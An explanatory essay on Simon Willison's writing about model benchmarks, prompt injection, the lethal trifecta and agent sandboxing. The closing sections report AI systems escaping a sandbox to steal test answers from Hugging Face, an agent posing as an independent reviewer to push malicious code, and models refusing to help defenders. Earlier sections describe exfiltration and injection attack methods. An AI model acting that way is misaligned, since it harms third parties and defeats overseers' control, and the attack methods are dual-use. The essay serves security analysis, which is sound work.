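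Dylan Castillo carried out the check properly in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, which made 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5, and he averaged the three. Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of the 48 combinations. Since some combinations are simply harder to draw, he then fitted a regression that splits each score into parts:

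score = model's general level + difficulty of the combination + model's extra for pelicans + extra for bicycles + extra for a pelican on a bicycle

A model trained for the test should have a large final term. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.12). Of the 21 extras he tested, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's extra for bicycles passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and about one in 21 should pass by chance.

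This is better evidence against blatant cheating than against a small amount, because the margins of error were about 0.6 points either way. The extras also compare each model with the average of the seven, so if all seven companies had trained on pelicans equally, the regression would have attributed the benefit to the combination being easier to draw. Castillo notes that he can't detect training on SVG drawing in general. Willison (2026) praised the work and said it was far more thorough than his own spot checks had ever been.

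### How the test stopped ranking models

The test already had a different problem by then. In the spring, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) compared two models released on the same day, a 20.9-gigabyte file from Alibaba that ran on Willison's laptop and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The laptop model drew the better pelican, and Opus got the bicycle frame wrong. In his lightning talk that May, Willison concluded that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

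Willison was sure that the laptop models were much weaker overall. In November 2025, when coding agents became reliable enough for daily work, he thought Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican, but most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5.

Less familiar subjects could still reveal differences between models. Willison took a reader's suggestion and asked for a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. GLM-5.1, a 1.5-terabyte model, drew an animated one captioned "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk". A Qwen model he ran locally drew a cat-like creature on a motorcycle.

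In late 2026 Willison was still publishing pelicans with almost every release, now mainly in grids that show what each model draws at each effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon on high took 4 minutes 11 seconds to draw a bird in a sailor cap with a fish in its basket, at a cost of 20.31 cents. Gemini 4 Hydrogen on low drew a plain bird with no scenery in 10 seconds for 2.25 cents. Such comparisons are probably more useful than a ranking for deciding whether a higher setting is worth paying for. Models from the same company also draw in a similar style, which he has used to guess which company made an unnamed preview model.

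Willison added a much harder task for the strongest models, which was to use real map data to make a 3D animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. He thought Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did this better than OpenAI's two newest models. The pelican prompt can still reveal flaws in a model's drawing, though. On 23 November, Willison (2026) wrote that GLM-5.4's bicycle didn't look as if it would steer.

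### Laptop models and the best open-weight models

In the May 2026 talk, Willison said that models that fit on a laptop were "a lot weaker than the frontier" but had "started wildly outperforming expectations". The best open-weight models of any size have since come much closer to the closed ones. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 55 points on its index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra had 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The closed models' lead then grew again, and by 18 November Google was quoting a score of 61 for Gemini 4 Neon.

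That comparison doesn't settle how good laptop models are, because the large open-weight models are far too big to run on a laptop. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, is an 893-gigabyte download. Results from the models that do fit are uneven. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an 18-gigabyte file that Willison tried in August, drew all the parts of a pelican and a bicycle but jumbled them together. In November, though, Qwen 3.8 27B managed to interpret the raw weights of a machine learning model on his laptop, an example Willison took from a paper in which GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models had done the same.

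## Prompt injection, the lethal trifecta and his view of larger risks

A model that can use tools can also misuse them if a stranger tells it to. Willison ended his July 2023 North Bay Python talk with this problem, called prompt injection, and gave two examples. The first was an application that translates whatever the user types into French. Its prompt contains the developer's instructions followed by the user's text. When the user asked for the language of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, the model produced it. The second was an imaginary email assistant called Marvin, which can read and change its owner's mail. A stranger emails Marvin and asks it to forward any messages about password resets and then delete the evidence. The pirate request is harmless, but the email could let an attacker take over the owner's accounts.

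Both attacks work because the application joins its own instructions and the outside text into one prompt, which reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally strict separation. Willison did not discover the attack. The first post in his blog series *Prompt injection*, from September 2022, opens with what Riley Goodside had published the day before.

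Chat models use special tokens to mark the source of each piece of text, but only training teaches them to follow these markers. In June 2026, Willison wrote about research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a text's style influences models more than its markers do. A model could mistake text that resembled its own reasoning for its own. When the researchers reworded the attacks to remove this resemblance, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, although both versions meant the same to a human reader.

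In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that many people take "prompt injection" to mean tricking a model directly, which is closer to jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Prompt injection targets an application, and the attacker may want an action the model is supposed to perform, such as forwarding an email. But the techniques overlap. Days before the 2023 talk, Andy Zou and colleagues had published an automated way to find jailbreaks on open-weight models, and the same jailbreaks worked on closed models. Willison asked how anyone was supposed to beat prompt injection given this result.

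### A filter that catches 99 percent

Willison rejects the obvious defence, which is to filter incoming text for attacks, often with a second model. He argued against it in a 2022 post titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI", and again in the LangChain webinar of May 2023, where he appeared with speakers from Nvidia and the security company Robust Intelligence. He argued that catching 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

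If a filter stops each attack with probability *q* and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, then

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − *q*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a filter that stops 99.9 percent of attacks, the chance is about 10 percent for a hundred attempts and about 63 percent for a thousand.

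Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same message a hundred times to a filter that always classifies it the same way amounts to one attempt, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a successful message against every customer of the same product. The 99 percent is an average over a particular set of test attacks, and attackers can write new ones.

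*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, using attacks that adapted after each failure. Its 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison reported that the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. PIGuard, the defence that did best, stopped every fixed attack but let through 71 percent of the automated adaptive ones. Human participants in a 500-person competition defeated all the defences.

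The Economist suggested in September 2025 that software builders should work like Victorian engineers, who relied on tolerances and redundancy because they could not be sure of their materials. Willison mostly agreed that this approach suits building on language models. It suits security less well, because redundancy helps when parts fail by chance, but an attacker can search for an input that gets past every layer.

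### The lethal trifecta

Even if a model follows an attacker's instructions, its designers can limit what the attacker gains. AI Engineer's write-up of Willison's June 2024 keynote lists protecting private data among the hard problems. In the keynote, he warned about a leak that uses an ordinary chatbot feature, the display of images from the web. The attacker injects instructions for the model to add private text to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The user's browser then sends the text to that server when it requests the image, without the user clicking anything.

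The problem still appeared in products in 2026. In January, Willison described an email that made Superhuman's AI assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker. Superhuman allowed images only from a list of permitted sites, but the list included the site that hosts Google Forms, and a form will store data sent to it in an image request.

In 2025 Willison turned these cases into a general rule, which he presented in his June keynote and in a talk two months later. A system has what he calls the lethal trifecta if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick such a system into leaking the private data. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft.

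The August talk, *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025), applied the rule to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI applications. The protocol lets users combine tools from different makers, so someone who connects one tool that reads email and another that opens web pages may have assembled the trifecta, even if each seemed harmless alone.

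Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, because an assistant that can't see private data or read anything from outside is not much use. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Willison liked it because it relies on fixed rules rather than another model's judgement. He also concluded that ChatGPT's normal settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

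Fixed rules can have holes too. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had already opened linked to. This stopped an attacker from making it build an address containing private data. But Ayush Paul built a site on which the choice of links spelled out the user's details letter by letter, and obtained a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. Fixing a rule is much easier than making a model less likely to follow malicious instructions, which is a good reason to prefer rules where they are sufficient.

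Google DeepMind's CaMeL tries to build the missing separation between instructions and untrusted text into the whole system. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the program may send it to a given destination. A malicious email could still corrupt a summary, but it could not add a step that forwards the inbox. Willison called the design promising but said it does not help users who mix and match tools themselves.

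The trifecta covers only the theft of data, and Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that prompt injection carries "even nastier risks". An agent that can change things doesn't need access to secrets to do damage. The coding tool Cline, for example, used an AI agent to sort bug reports and gave it no access to important secrets. But Adnan Khan found that instructions in the title of a bug report could make the agent plant files in a cache that Cline's release process also used, and that process held the publishing credentials. Cline did not act promptly on Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of the tool. The altered version only installed another program, but it could have done far worse.

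Meta's security researchers had just proposed a broader rule, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these:

- untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate externally

Willison liked it a lot, then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems could change only things that don't matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Neither rule covers accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Willison treats these as a separate problem and worries about them less than about attacks.

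### Running agents anyway

Willison has not always followed his own advice. He began *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025), an October talk to Claude Code users, by recommending that they always switch off the tool's permission prompts. He was getting "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was also deeply concerned about the risks. He said the only credible solution was to run the agent in a sandbox. If the sandbox holds no private data and can reach few outside addresses, an attacker has little to steal and few ways to get it out.

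In a Hacker News discussion of the talk, matthewdgreen objected that the code eventually leaves the sandbox, so if an attacker has taken control of the agent and nobody reviews its work closely, whoever runs the finished program is in danger. Another commenter replied that the talk was about a different problem, how to run the agent safely. That is fair, but a sandbox still can't make up for the code review that Willison later admitted to skipping.

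By February 2026 many people were running an assistant much like Marvin at home. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that connects to its owner's messaging apps, had become hugely popular within three months of its first published code. In his May 2026 lightning talk, Willison used the general name for such programs, Claws, and compared them to Doctor Octopus's mechanical arms in *Spider-Man 2*, which are safe until something damages the chip that restrains them. A Claw that reads messages from strangers, has access to its owner's private data and can send replies combines all three elements of the lethal trifecta.

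Fernando Irarrázaval tested his OpenClaw assistant by inviting the public to extract a secret from it by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and Willison was surprised that none succeeded. A filter that stopped 99 percent of them would have let about 60 through. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions on what it must never do in response to an email. Willison credited AI companies' efforts to train models to resist such attacks.

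The 99 percent argument can also be used to put a rough upper limit on the success rate here. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 6,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.05 percent, so the true rate for attempts like these is probably lower. But the attempts came from volunteers using one channel, and Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might get through. He still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

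In July 2026 Willison told the Claude Code team that he still mostly ran their product without restrictions and felt "incredibly guilty about it", though he had recently begun using auto mode by default. In auto mode, a second model reviews each proposed action and the conversation so far, then allows or blocks the action. Cat Wu said that almost everyone at Anthropic used it and that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". She said it was much safer than the average human reviewer, but did not claim that it caught everything. Her team also uses a separate program to add passwords to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing them.

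Anthropic published its evidence in August. It had paid 1,053 people to work with the agent, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of participants refused the command, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the success rate is below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit is nearer 4 percent.

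Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it that he said worked 80 percent of the time. The attack tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website. The attack still shows that good results against injected instructions don't make an unsandboxed agent safe.

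### Whether the problem is still unsolved

In 2025 Willison predicted a major breach within six months. He then predicted a "Challenger disaster" in coding-agent security in 2026, named after the space shuttle NASA lost in 1986 on the programme's 25th flight. In April 2026 Lenny's Newsletter still listed prompt injection as unsolved in its summary of an interview with him. In November 2026 his podcast interview with Rachitsky covered "the Challenger disaster that didn't happen".

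The expected disaster hasn't happened, but that is weak evidence that the problem has been solved, since the comparison was about how earlier successes had made people careless. The measured attack rates are better evidence. In 2023, "we don't know how to fix this" described both the models and the products built on them. The best models now resist most of the attacks researchers try, and designers know how to block particular routes for stealing data. But nobody has made a model that reliably distinguishes instructions from data, so there is still no known fix for anyone who needs a guarantee.

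### From the phone keyboard to accidental cyberattacks

When Willison compared language models with a phone keyboard in 2023, he joked that his keyboard seemed unlikely to break free and take over the world. He gave this as one of the reasons he was not particularly worried about "terminator AI apocalypse scenarios".

The inference was weak even then. A model produces text by predicting the next token, but that does not limit what can happen when other software acts on the text. Marvin, an example in the same talk, could delete email by predicting tokens. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a model without tools cannot act by itself, and that learning to continue text does not obviously give it a goal to pursue. By 2026, however, developers were giving models tools and rewarding them for completing tasks.

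*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes what such models could do. In July, OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. Their sandbox allowed them only to install software packages through an intermediary program. The models found an unknown flaw in that program, used it to reach the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have the solutions. They broke into its production database and took the solutions.

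Willison urged readers not to dismiss this as a marketing stunt. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI later indicated that the models had been in training at the time. Willison suspected this was the key to what went wrong. Training of this kind rewards models for correct answers even when the answers are stolen.

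Days later, something similar happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found 19 cases in 122 test runs where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst of these, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project, used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The attempts failed. Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had switched off the safety filters and deliberately given the agents internet access.

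No outsider tricked the models in either incident, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. Sandboxing is Willison's favourite remedy, but the models in the OpenAI case escaped from a common type of sandbox. How well a sandbox works depends partly on how good the model inside it is at finding flaws. In August he responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm.

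*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarised two public letters from that July. In one, 235 companies defended open-weight models, arguing partly that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. The other, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies on the letter's first day, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. He did not say whether he agreed with the request, but wrote that "you can see why people are taking that risk more seriously", citing examples such as Anthropic producing 80 percent of its code with Claude Code and a Chinese model designing a chip.

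In November 2026 he was still "not so scared" of an AI takeover, but for different reasons. Willison argued that agents lack agency, meaning the ability to decide what to change about the world and why, and that people are very good at adapting. He called this a very optimistic view. The first reason is not very reassuring after the Hugging Face attack, because the models needed only a goal that somebody had given them. The second has some support, since Hugging Face detected the attack and revoked the credentials itself. But it had to use an open-weight model from China to analyse the evidence, because commercial models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and the models refused to help. Willison also trusts people inside the AI companies to react if things become frightening, though more than a thousand of them had just asked for help developing the tools to do so.
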